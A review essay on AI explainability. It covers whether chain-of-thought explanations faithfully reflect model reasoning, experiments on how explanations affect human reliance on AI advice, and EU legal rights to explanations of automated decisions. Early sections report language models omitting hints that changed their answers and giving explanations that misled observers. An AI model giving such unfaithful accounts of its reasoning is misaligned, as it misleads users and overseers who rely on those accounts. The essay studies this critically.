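Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests treat incomplete explanations as false ones. A network carries out many calculations at once, so an explanation a few paragraphs long has to leave some out. When they applied other measures of faithfulness, many of the explanations that had failed the hint test passed, more than half in some models. Models also mentioned hints more often when they could use more computation to answer.

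*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a forum post, suggests how this might happen. A hint may nudge the model at each step, so that the reasoning is genuine but leans towards the hinted answer. If mentioning the hint doesn't help the model finish the task, the model may leave it out.

This is a fair reply to the claim that chains of thought are merely invented afterwards, but it is less reassuring for someone deciding whether to trust an answer. Like the cherry-picked explanations that Martens and colleagues describe, a chain of thought can list true reasons and leave out the decisive one. In the hint tests, the omitted reason was usually the one that had changed the answer.

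Chains of thought may be more reliable when the task is hard enough that the model needs to write its reasoning down. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports evidence for this, and Anthropic acknowledged that its own questions were too easy to require written reasoning. The review also cites evidence that models sometimes go on "reasoning" long after they have settled on an answer, so a long and careful argument may have had no effect on the result.

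The most encouraging evidence comes from a different kind of test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answers to similar questions. For instance, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. The observer then has to predict what the model will decide about another patient who differs in one or two respects. The score is

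(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If an observer is right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the explanations remove 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, for a score of 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the scores ranged from 11% to about 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have access to some information about themselves that an outsider lacks.

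This test resembles Günther and colleagues' test, since both concern what an explanation reveals about other cases. Günther and colleagues' theorems describe what a reader can be sure of when the model could be almost anything, while Mayne and colleagues measure what happens with real models, which are apparently regular enough for explanations to help. But the observers were other language models, so the result doesn't show that people would predict equally well. Most of the errors remained even with the best explanations.

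Some explanations made predictions worse. Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, misled all five observers. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, and its explanation was that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, although anyone who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would not. Such cases were not mainly about sex or race. When models assessed people's incomes, for example, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed.

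Developers are trying to make stated reasoning more faithful, but they have no agreed measure to aim for. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that training a model to do better on one measure may not improve it on another. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some results but use different measures, and Google DeepMind does not report results systematically in its safety reports. A hospital choosing between these companies' models can compare their accuracy on dozens of public tests, but not how faithfully they describe their own reasoning.

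## Whether explanations lead people to trust AI when they should

Even a perfectly faithful explanation is of little use if people react to it wrongly. DARPA wanted users to trust AI more when it is right and less when it is wrong. Researchers have run many experiments on whether explanations have this effect, and the results seem to conflict, largely because the researchers measured different things.

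### One hundred decisions

Suppose a loan officer has 100 applications to approve or refuse, and an AI system recommends the right decision for 80 of them. When the system doesn't explain its recommendations, she accepts 80% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. She therefore makes 72 correct decisions, 64 by accepting right recommendations and 8 by rejecting wrong ones.

The bank then adds explanations to the advice. They might just make it more persuasive, so that she accepts more of it whether it is right or wrong, or they might help her tell good advice from bad.

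| | No explanations | Explanations that persuade | Explanations that help her judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 64 | 72 | 72 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | 12 | 14 | 8 |
| All advice accepted (of 100) | 76 | 86 | 80 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 72 | 78 | 84 |

Researchers who counted only how often she agreed with the AI would prefer the persuasive explanations, while those who counted only her correct decisions would see an improvement with both kinds of explanation. But with the persuasive explanations she still makes two more mistakes than the AI would make alone, so the bank would do better without her. Researchers have to look separately at how she responds to right and wrong advice to tell the two kinds of explanation apart.

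Persuading people to accept more of an AI's advice improves their decisions only if the AI is usually right. Suppose a person decides 100 cases with advice from an AI that is right in 80 of them. If an explanation makes her accept 10 percentage points more of both the correct and the incorrect advice, she gains eight correct decisions and loses two. If the AI were right in only 50 cases, she would gain five and lose five. An experiment with a very accurate AI can therefore make an explanation look helpful when it has only made people follow the AI more often.

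### Beer reviews and law school questions

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that in eight earlier studies reporting benefits from explanations, the AI alone did better than people working with it. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. It is therefore unclear whether the explanations helped people think or persuaded them to copy the more accurate AI more often.

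Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online. Some judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, and others answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. One group worked without the AI. A second saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. Other groups also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in a review or a short argument for an answer to a logic question.

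On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, so people and the AI corrected some of each other's mistakes. When people also saw an explanation of the AI's answer, they were right 88% of the time, which was not significantly different. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

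These averages combined two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explanations mostly persuaded people to accept the AI's answer, so people did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the AI's mistakes on book reviews were so obvious that people learned to rely on it less.

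The researchers also tried better explanations, for which one of them picked the most convincing phrases in each review by hand. Like the AI's own explanations, these supported either one answer or both, depending on how confident the AI was. On beer reviews, 70% of the people who saw the hand-picked phrases called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. The explanations would have looked successful in a survey, but the people who saw them were not significantly more accurate than those who saw only the AI's confidence.

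A bank can show an officer a confidence score, such as "62% sure", far more easily than it can design a good explanation, and in this experiment the score worked about as well.

### Apartments with too many bathrooms

Most of the explanations of reviews in that experiment came from LIME, so a supporter of interpretable models might expect better results if people could see how the model really worked. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 3,800 people, who estimated the selling prices of New York apartments using a simple formula. Some people saw the formula and its weights, while others saw only the price it predicted. The formula used either two or eight facts about each apartment. All the versions predicted the same price for almost every apartment, so any difference in behaviour had to come from what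 people could see.

People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what it would predict, so they did understand it better. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had an eight-fact black box, although both groups would have made better estimates by following the model more. In the first experiment, people with the two-fact formula also said they were slightly more confident in its predictions, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. Transparency therefore appeared to increase trust when measured by the questionnaire, but not when measured by people's estimates.

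The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced the apartment much too high. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this bad price than people who saw only a black box, although seeing a model's rules had helped Caruana's team notice the strange one about asthma. The same thing happened when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices cut to a tenth.

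Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people were too busy with the numbers to notice the apartment's odd layout. In another experiment, they added a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the gap between the groups almost disappeared. People who saw the formula also corrected its mistakes better when they had to make their own estimate first.

The experiments show that a person using a model to make a decision may overlook a visible fault. Interpretable models could still be useful for finding faults, because the participants were members of the public who spent a few minutes estimating a price, which was not their job. Caruana's team had much longer and was looking for faults in the model.

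### Explanations with nothing in them

People may also respond to being given a reason without paying much attention to it. Social psychologists have found that people are more likely to grant a request that comes with a justification, even an empty one. Researchers call empty explanations "placebic". For example, an app might recommend soup "because soup is the best choice for you".

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues gave 30 people a prototype app that recommended food. One group got no explanations, one got placebic explanations and one got real ones. The placebic explanations seemed to produce about as much reported trust as the real ones. With so few people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference, and Eiband and colleagues claimed only that placebic explanations "may" have this effect.

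Later results are mixed. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes one study in which people agreed with an AI much more often when it gave placebic explanations than when it gave none. In another, such explanations increased trust only if people thought they came from a human. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to pick out winning and losing songs from the Eurovision Song Contest. Participants who received plausible explanations that did not match what the AI had done were less likely to follow it than those who received no explanation.

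An empty, or "placebic", explanation may win as much trust as a real one, but it doesn't help people as much with a task. *Beyond Satisfaction* found that people learning to solve chess puzzles did better on tests after explanations they could act on than after placebic ones. A study that measured only trust might have missed this difference.

The content of an explanation sometimes makes little difference partly because people don't read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict which university students would drop out. Participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong option, and 87% of the people shown that explanation missed the instruction. The test was rather unfair, because it came in the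 easiest case, when the AI had just agreed with everyone's first answer and people had little reason to read on. But in 44.8% of all cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice.

Their accuracy still rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the advice. That figure includes people who got no explanation, and the AI itself was right 73% of the time, so the improvement could have come entirely from its suggestions.

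People will often follow an AI that gives no reasons. In *Right, No Matter Why* (Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2023), 300 people rated how likely ten health claims were to be true. They then saw the verdict of a supposed AI fact-checker, which was wrong half the time. Even when they were told only that a claim was probably true or false, more than half moved their rating towards the verdict. Whether they also got an explanation, and whether it was plausible, often made less difference than getting a verdict.

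This is good evidence against the claim that people won't trust AI without explanations, but it doesn't support the claim that they should, because this fact-checker was no more accurate than chance.

### Fluent reasons from language models

Language models can write explanations that are much easier to read than a list of feature attributions, but so far this has not solved the problem of getting people to trust AI when they should. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people made predictions from census or student data with an AI's help. Some saw only the AI's prediction, and others also saw an explanation that a language model had written in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of the styles significantly affected accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when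 they saw none. This effect seemed to disappear when the explanation was extremely persuasive, perhaps because people found it unconvincing.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations in plain language increased "appropriate reliance", meaning that people accepted right advice or rejected wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the researchers found no significant difference between right and wrong advice in how much the explanations affected people's willingness to follow it. They warn against reading the increase as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

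The 100 loan applications show how both findings can be true. The persuasive explanations also increased the officer's appropriate reliance, from 72 cases to 78, although she accepted more wrong advice. A single score for appropriate reliance, which sounds like what DARPA wanted, can rise just because people agree more often with an AI that is usually right.

### Mazes, and the cost of checking

The best evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance comes from Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They start from the idea that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of being right. If reading the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will accept the AI's answer without checking it. They suggest this is why earlier experiments found so little benefit from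 explanations.

They tested the idea with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, the explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted path made no clear difference in small or medium mazes. People could solve the small ones easily anyway. In the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side, the path reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate. People could check the path much faster than they could solve the maze.

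The researchers then replaced the highlighted path with written directions ("left, left, up, right"). The benefit disappeared, although the directions contained the same information. When they instead made the mistake more obvious by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall, nobody followed the AI's wrong answers. Only 15 people saw that version, so the true rate is unlikely to be exactly zero. In another experiment, people relied less on wrong advice when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent.

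Vasconcelos and colleagues show that over-reliance is not inevitable. Their results may also help explain why students lost trust in the husky classifier when LIME highlighted the snow, since anyone can see at a glance that snow is not part of a wolf.

But a maze is an unusually favourable case, because a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is right, however the AI found it. A list of Shapley values offers no such proof, so a loan officer who learns that debts lowered an applicant's score by 0.25 still can't tell whether the applicant would have repaid the loan. The maze experiments therefore support giving people a way to check the answer, which may have little to do with how the model reached it.

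Two more recent reports fit this reading. One is *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), in which people could use citations to trace a chatbot's claims about a set of data back to the analysis behind them. In one experiment, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate when they had citations than when they had no explanation. In another, people tended to rate incorrect claims as less accurate when they had citations. Appropriate trust requires this pattern, although participants were rating claims, not making decisions with anything at stake.

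*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) summarises earlier experiments that compared two kinds of explanation, one highlighting the important inputs and the other showing similar past cases. Only the similar cases improved people's overall performance. A loan officer who sees what happened to two similar borrowers has some evidence she can weigh herself, which she doesn't get from seeing an applicant's income highlighted.

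But extra information does not always help people recognise a good answer. *Trust Me on This* (2026) tested how explanations changed people's opinions of pairs of AI-written search answers in which one answer was objectively better. People sometimes trusted the worse answer.

### Why the reviews disagree

Several teams have pooled the results of many studies and reached conclusions that at first look contradictory. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a real but weak correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, which means that differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust (0.20²).

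Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust with surveys, and the others used methods such as interviews and observation. Atf and Lewis could therefore show that people tend to express more trust in more explainable systems, but not whether that trust was deserved. They also mention that the correlation may be so low because trust has other sources. Residents of a Vienna district who helped design an app for tracking their carbon footprint appreciated a detailed account of how it worked, but they trusted it mostly because it was made by researchers rather than a for-profit company.

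Studies of stated trust have had very different results. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people scored higher on a trust questionnaire after seeing explanations as rules, pictures or text. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations never increased stated trust, and they reduced it for a classifier that was right 97% of the time. Its explanations were statistical or random, and may have looked strange to people who expected it to think as they do. If so, the explanations made people's trust less appropriate by lowering it.

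In *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker* (2021), Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues showed 750 people a video of a chatbot diagnosing either migraine or temporal arteritis, a much rarer inflammation of the arteries. For migraine, neither the kind of explanation nor its absence made a significant difference to trust. For temporal arteritis, the differences were larger but still not statistically significant. They suggest that explanations matter more when people know little about the disease, which is plausible but needs a stronger test.

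Doctors and other clinicians are a harder test than the general public, because they know the subject and have to answer for their decisions. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, found only ten studies of them in a search that ended in March 2023. Explanations increased trust in five and had no clear effect in three. In the other two, the result depended on the explanation. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias, and one involved only two physicians. Four of the larger ones show how differently the researchers went about measuring trust:

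| Participants | What the researchers measured | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| 295 physicians in Taiwan | Answers to a survey about using AI | Physicians were more willing to trust and use AI if they found its results explainable |
| Pathologists and related professionals | Whether they thought explanations increased their trust | 70% said yes |
| 223 physicians reading X-rays | Accuracy and confidence in their own diagnosis | Non-radiologists became more accurate, radiologists did not, and neither group's confidence changed much |
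| 41 physicians and pharmacists who prescribe chemotherapy | Trust ratings and interviews | They were more inclined to accept explained advice, but no better at spotting wrong advice |

The first two studies count as evidence that explanations increase trust, and the third as evidence that they have no effect on it. But the third is arguably the most encouraging for patients, because some of the doctors made better diagnoses. The fourth shows the same problem as the beer reviews, but among professionals.

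Newer studies of health workers have often measured stated trust too. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic who were trying out a screening tool. The psychologists valued charts showing the tool's uncertainty and the factors for and against each prediction, and also wanted ongoing evidence of how well it performed. Such interviews are good for learning what clinicians want, but they can't show whether clinicians would follow the tool when they should.

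O'Callahan, Sitters and colleagues (2026), in *Describe or Direct?*, had 20 medical imaging students fix problems in staff rosters. A language model either described the problem or recommended a solution. The students reported more trust in the recommendations and made fewer failed attempts with them (3.1 on average, against 4.1), but the difference in failed attempts was not statistically significant and could be due to chance. Every student got explanations of some kind, so the study can't show what would have happened without them.

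The largest reviews measured performance. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. To combine results from very different tasks, it expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. On average, people working with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to either result.

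This doesn't contradict Atf and Lewis. Explanations could make people say they trust a system more without changing their decisions, as they did in the first apartment experiment. They could also make people accept more good advice and more bad advice, so that the effects on accuracy roughly cancel out, as happened with beer reviews. In both cases, a questionnaire or a count of how often people agreed with the system would show an effect, but a measure of accuracy would not.

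The 2024 review compared experiments that used explanations with others that didn't, but these differed in many other ways, and useful explanations in some could have cancelled out harmful ones in others. Whether people were better than the AI at the task did make a clear difference. Vaccaro and colleagues cite a team that ran the same experiment with different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time both when spotting fake hotel reviews and when identifying birds. People working alone were right about the hotel reviews 55% of the time, and the AI's help raised this to 69%, still below the AI alone. They were right about the birds 81% of the time, and the AI's help raised this to 90%. People who are good at a task are probably also better at noticing when the AI is wrong. If so, a bank might gain more from training its loan officers than from explaining its model to them.

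In October 2026 the same researchers published a much larger review, this time of generative AI such as chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read the studies, and pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. As before, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. This time, however, explanations were associated with a larger improvement over people working alone.

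That is the most favourable result for explanations in any of these reviews, but it is hard to interpret. Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory. They tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways. They report no similar link between explanations and whether a person working with AI did better than either alone, although only 171 of the results allowed that comparison.

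Persuasive explanations would also help people do better than they do alone. If the loan officer would make 70 correct decisions without AI, the persuasive explanations raise that to 78 and the useful ones to 84, so both would count as a success when compared with her working alone. Only the useful ones take her past the 80 that the AI gets right by itself. To find out which kind chatbots give people, researchers would need to report how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice, with and without the explanation.

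## Whether a legal right to an explanation helps the person judged

Most people in those experiments had to decide whether to follow an AI system's advice. A refused loan applicant, by contrast, faces a decision that has already gone against her, and if it is wrong she wants it changed. Some people defend explanations for this reason. They think an explanation succeeds if it helps her get a bad decision corrected, even if she ends up trusting the bank less.

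The EU's highest court reasoned similarly in February 2025, in a dispute over a phone contract that would have cost €10 a month.

### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone company turned down a customer, whom the court papers call CK, because an automated assessment had found her uncreditworthy. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells credit scores. CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy entitled it to tell her nothing more.

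Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and said only that it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic facts about her. The score suggested that her credit was very good, which made the refusal even harder to understand. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that the company had broken the GDPR.

CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the judgment. The city refused because it thought Dun & Bradstreet had already done enough, although the company had told her nothing new since losing the case. She sued again, and the Vienna court asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before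 and after hers, so that she could check the information. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

### What the court required

The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. This largely settled the dispute of 2016 and 2017 over whether the GDPR contains such a right. The court argued mainly that people can't properly use their GDPR rights to state their view of an automated decision and contest it unless they understand the reasons for it. This argument doesn't depend on whether explanations affect trust.

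The court could apply this to a credit agency because it had already ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German agency SCHUFA, that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without that ruling, the agency could have said that it had decided nothing, and the lender could have said that it did not know how the score was calculated.

Under the 2025 ruling, a company has to explain, concisely and in plain language, "the procedure and principles actually applied". Because of the word "actually", a plausible story that does not match what the system did would not be enough. Neither would a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because most people could not understand them. A bank that uses several thousand decision trees therefore could not comply by printing them out, and it could not excuse itself by saying that the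 model is too complex to explain.

It is hard to explain a complex model both faithfully and briefly. The court suggested doing so by telling CK how far different data about her would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and the court said only that the Vienna judges "could" find it sufficient. Unlike a feature attribution, it directly shows an applicant how a change in her data would have affected the result, and the bank can easily check it.

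A single counterfactual might still not be enough, because the court also wanted people to understand which of their data the system had used. If the bank tells the loan applicant only that it would have approved her with debts of £7,000, she won't learn that the model also used her postcode. The safest reading of the ruling is probably that the bank should give her both a list of the data it used and one or more counterfactuals.

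The court also dealt with the contradiction between CK's good score and the refusal. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent the phone company a different assessment from the one it showed her, she had a right to see that assessment and to an explanation of why the two differed. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Austrian court still had to decide the case.

### Secrets that a judge can see

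Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data if doing so would compromise a company's trade secrets. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see.

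This is a real change, because a company can no longer withhold information simply by calling it a trade secret. But the applicant might never see the information that would prove the explanation true. The expert wanted CK to be able to check Dun & Bradstreet's account against other scores. If those scores are confidential, a judge or official may have to check the account for her, and will need the time and skill to do so.

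*Enabling contestation*, a dissertation about AI systems that help judges, also treats explanation as a way to contest decisions and warns that developers' trade secrets could block it. It argues that courts should deal with such obstacles while a system is still in development.

### Two newer rights

The EU has since added two more rights to an explanation. One is Article 86 of the AI Act, which applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and the decision seriously affects a person who thinks it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help a job applicant whom a manager rejected after looking at an AI ranking.

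Article 18 of the revised Consumer Credit Directive covers checks on whether a consumer can afford a loan. The consumer can ask for an explanation whenever the check involves automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer makes the final decision. She can also state her view and ask the lender to review its decision.

| | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 |
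|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Fully automated decisions with serious effects, including scores on which a lender draws strongly | Decisions based on listed high-risk AI systems, even if a person makes them | Credit checks on consumers that involve automated processing |
| What the person can learn | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | How the lender assessed her, including the logic and risks of the automated processing |
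| Position in December 2026 | Applies | Start date has passed, but its practical effect is uncertain | Depends on national laws, due to apply from 20 November 2026 |

The uncertainty about Article 86 comes from a change to the AI Act's timetable. In July, the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the regulation postponed the duties in Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, until 2 December 2027 for the kinds of high-risk systems that Article 86 covers. These include systems for recruitment and credit scoring, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

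ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology news site, reported that the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 did not move, so Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, appears to apply already. But the rules for deciding which systems count as high-risk are in the postponed part of Chapter III, so a company could argue that nobody can use Article 86 until December 2027. A court may have to decide.

The delay may matter little to people who apply for consumer loans. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law gives the same right, and Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, concludes that the credit directive applies to credit scoring instead.

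### Whether companies can supply what the law asks for

A company that wants to comply still needs a suitable way to explain its system. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) examined what several areas of European law would require of explanations, including data protection, product liability and the duties of people who manage other people's interests. They found that each area requires different properties and that no current method fully provides them. The methods fell short mainly in faithfulness and in estimating how confident one can be in an explanation.

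The 2025 ruling requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", so the explanation must be faithful. A bank could send every refused applicant a clear chart and still not know whether the chart was faithful, or therefore whether the bank was obeying the law.

Lawyers have also had trouble judging the explanations. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) showed legal scholars several technical explanations of automated decisions and could not establish that any one method complied with the GDPR. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2026), who ran the study, report that the explanations were hard to understand and lacked information. The scholars gave their opinions before the Court of Justice's ruling could guide them, and their views ranged from sceptical to optimistic. But if legal scholars struggle with such explanations, most loan applicants will too.

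The AI Act gives companies less guidance than the court did. For *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026), a legal expert sorted the Act's provisions into requirements, and the researchers translated these into demands on an explanation's faithfulness, robustness and complexity. They then ranked methods by how well they might meet these demands. Such a ranking is useful to developers, but it depends on the researchers' reading of the Act, which a judge might not share.

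Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, fear that such vague duties will become a "box-ticking" exercise. They think the American rule on credit refusals works better because it requires something definite. As they read it, a lender that cannot isolate the main factors behind a refusal is not allowed to use the system. They add that such a clear rule is workable only because it covers one narrow activity.

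### Asking for a justification instead

Górski argues that technical explanations produce "a form of regulatory fiction", in which companies comply on paper but consumers gain nothing they can use. This objection would remain even if the explanation methods were faithful. Developers made these methods for their own work. In earlier studies, Górski and colleagues showed lawyers texts in which a program had highlighted the passages that most influenced a model. The lawyers were used to facts, evidence and arguments, and were unsure what to make of the highlighting.

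Górski wants companies to justify their decisions. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion and the reasons that support it. A judge has to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that leads from them to her decision, but she doesn't have to report which neurons fired while she was thinking about the case. Górski thinks a bank should do the same, and that it cannot simply point to a credit score, just as a court cannot simply say that an expert witness has decided the case.

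In the loan example, the bank might justify its decision by saying that the applicant's debts are more than half her yearly income, that its lending rules treat this as a sign she may not be able to afford the repayments, and that it has a legal duty to check. She could reply that she has since repaid most of the debt, or that the bank has misread its own rules. A SHAP value of −0.25 for debt would give her much less to dispute.

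The weakness of this proposal is that a justification can be convincing without being the real reason. A judge's written reasons may also leave out what influenced her, but she made the decision herself, and a higher court can overturn it if the reasons don't support it. The bank employee would be justifying a score that a model produced. If the model had marked the applicant down for her postcode, the employee could still write a sensible letter about her debts. The letter would breach the 2025 ruling, but the applicant would have no way of noticing.

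Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications, with a layer of logical rules to keep them accurate. This could make the problem worse, since language models have made up arguments for answers they reached because of a hint.

One of his own examples shows what would be lost if a justification replaced the technical explanation. A 55-year-old learns that the bank would have approved his loan if he had been 50 or younger. He can't become younger, but he can use the information as evidence of age discrimination. A bank justifying its own decision would be unlikely to mention that his age affected it. People who want to contest a decision therefore need a faithful account of what the system used as well as a justification for using it.

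### Right reason, wrong advice

Refused applicants also want to know what to change before they apply again. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026), a study of language models that explain refusals, shows that an explanation can be faithful and easy to read and still not help them with this.

In one example, a family applying for public housing in the United States has more than $100,000 in assets and owns a home it could live in. Either fact alone makes the family ineligible. A language model's explanation gives only the excess assets as the reason. That reason is correct, and so is the regulation cited, but if the family reduces its assets and reapplies, the agency will refuse it again because of the home.

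The study used seven sets of rules. Three were simplified versions of American rules for food assistance, public housing and student aid, and four controlled access to computer systems. Because a program could apply the rules exactly, Arunkumar V could calculate whether changing the facts mentioned in an explanation could lead to approval. Arunkumar V calls this recourse validity. When a refusal has several reasons, an explanation has this property only if it mentions at least one changeable fact from each of them. In six of the seven sets, no single correct reason was enough in at least 95% of the refusals with several reasons.

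Twenty language models wrote a total of 141,750 explanations. The table shows how often their explanations had recourse validity when a refusal had several reasons and the models received a standard prompt.

| Language models | Share of explanations with recourse validity |
|---|---|
| 11 small open models | 23% to 70% |
| 4 larger open models | 44% to 97% |
| 5 leading commercial models | 92% to 99% |

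The leading models did well, but their average fell to 84% when a refusal had four or more separate reasons. The open models that had much room to improve all did better when asked to list every rule behind the refusal. Asking three small models what the person should change made almost no difference.

The test behind these figures was lenient, because an explanation passed if some change to the facts it mentioned would have led to approval, even a change it did not suggest. When Arunkumar V applied the exact changes the three small models proposed in answer to that question, only 17% to 21% of their explanations led to approval.

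For refusals with several reasons, a faithfulness test, which checks whether an explanation gives a true reason, was no better than chance at identifying which explanations could lead to approval. A strong language model identified them well when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. An agency could therefore pass a faithfulness test and still give people advice that fails.

The results don't carry over directly to credit scores. A scorecard adds up points, so one large improvement can make up for several weaknesses. The loan applicant with three points could reach the pass mark of six by improving either her income or her debts. But if the bank also had a strict minimum income, she could pay off her debts and still be refused. The cases were also artificial combinations of facts, so the percentages don't show how often real applicants get bad advice.

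No advice would help some applicants qualify. Under the three sets of benefit rules, between 45% and 86% of the refusals with several reasons were based on something the applicant could not reasonably change, such as citizenship. An honest explanation would include advice not to reapply, but the study did not measure whether the models gave that advice.

### What an imperfect reason is good for

Defenders of the right can reply that an explanation doesn't have to be complete to be useful. Suppose the bank tells the loan applicant only that her debts of £15,000 were too high, when she actually owes £5,000. She can spot the mistake without understanding the model, and ask the bank to correct the figure and review its decision. In the SCHUFA case, the woman who had been refused a loan wanted the agency to erase data that she said was wrong.

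CK's case also supports the reply, because it shows that when a company has to give a reason, the other side can test it. Dun & Bradstreet's account of her score contradicted the refusal, which helped the Vienna court see that the account was probably untrue.

The reply is strongest when the mistake is in the data, but people can often find such mistakes without an explanation. The Court of Justice pointed out that a separate part of Article 15 already gives people access to their data so that they can check it. An explanation can also show which entries mattered, which helps if the file has hundreds of them. But if an unfaithful explanation cited the applicant's income when a wrong debt figure had caused the refusal, she might check her payslips and give up.

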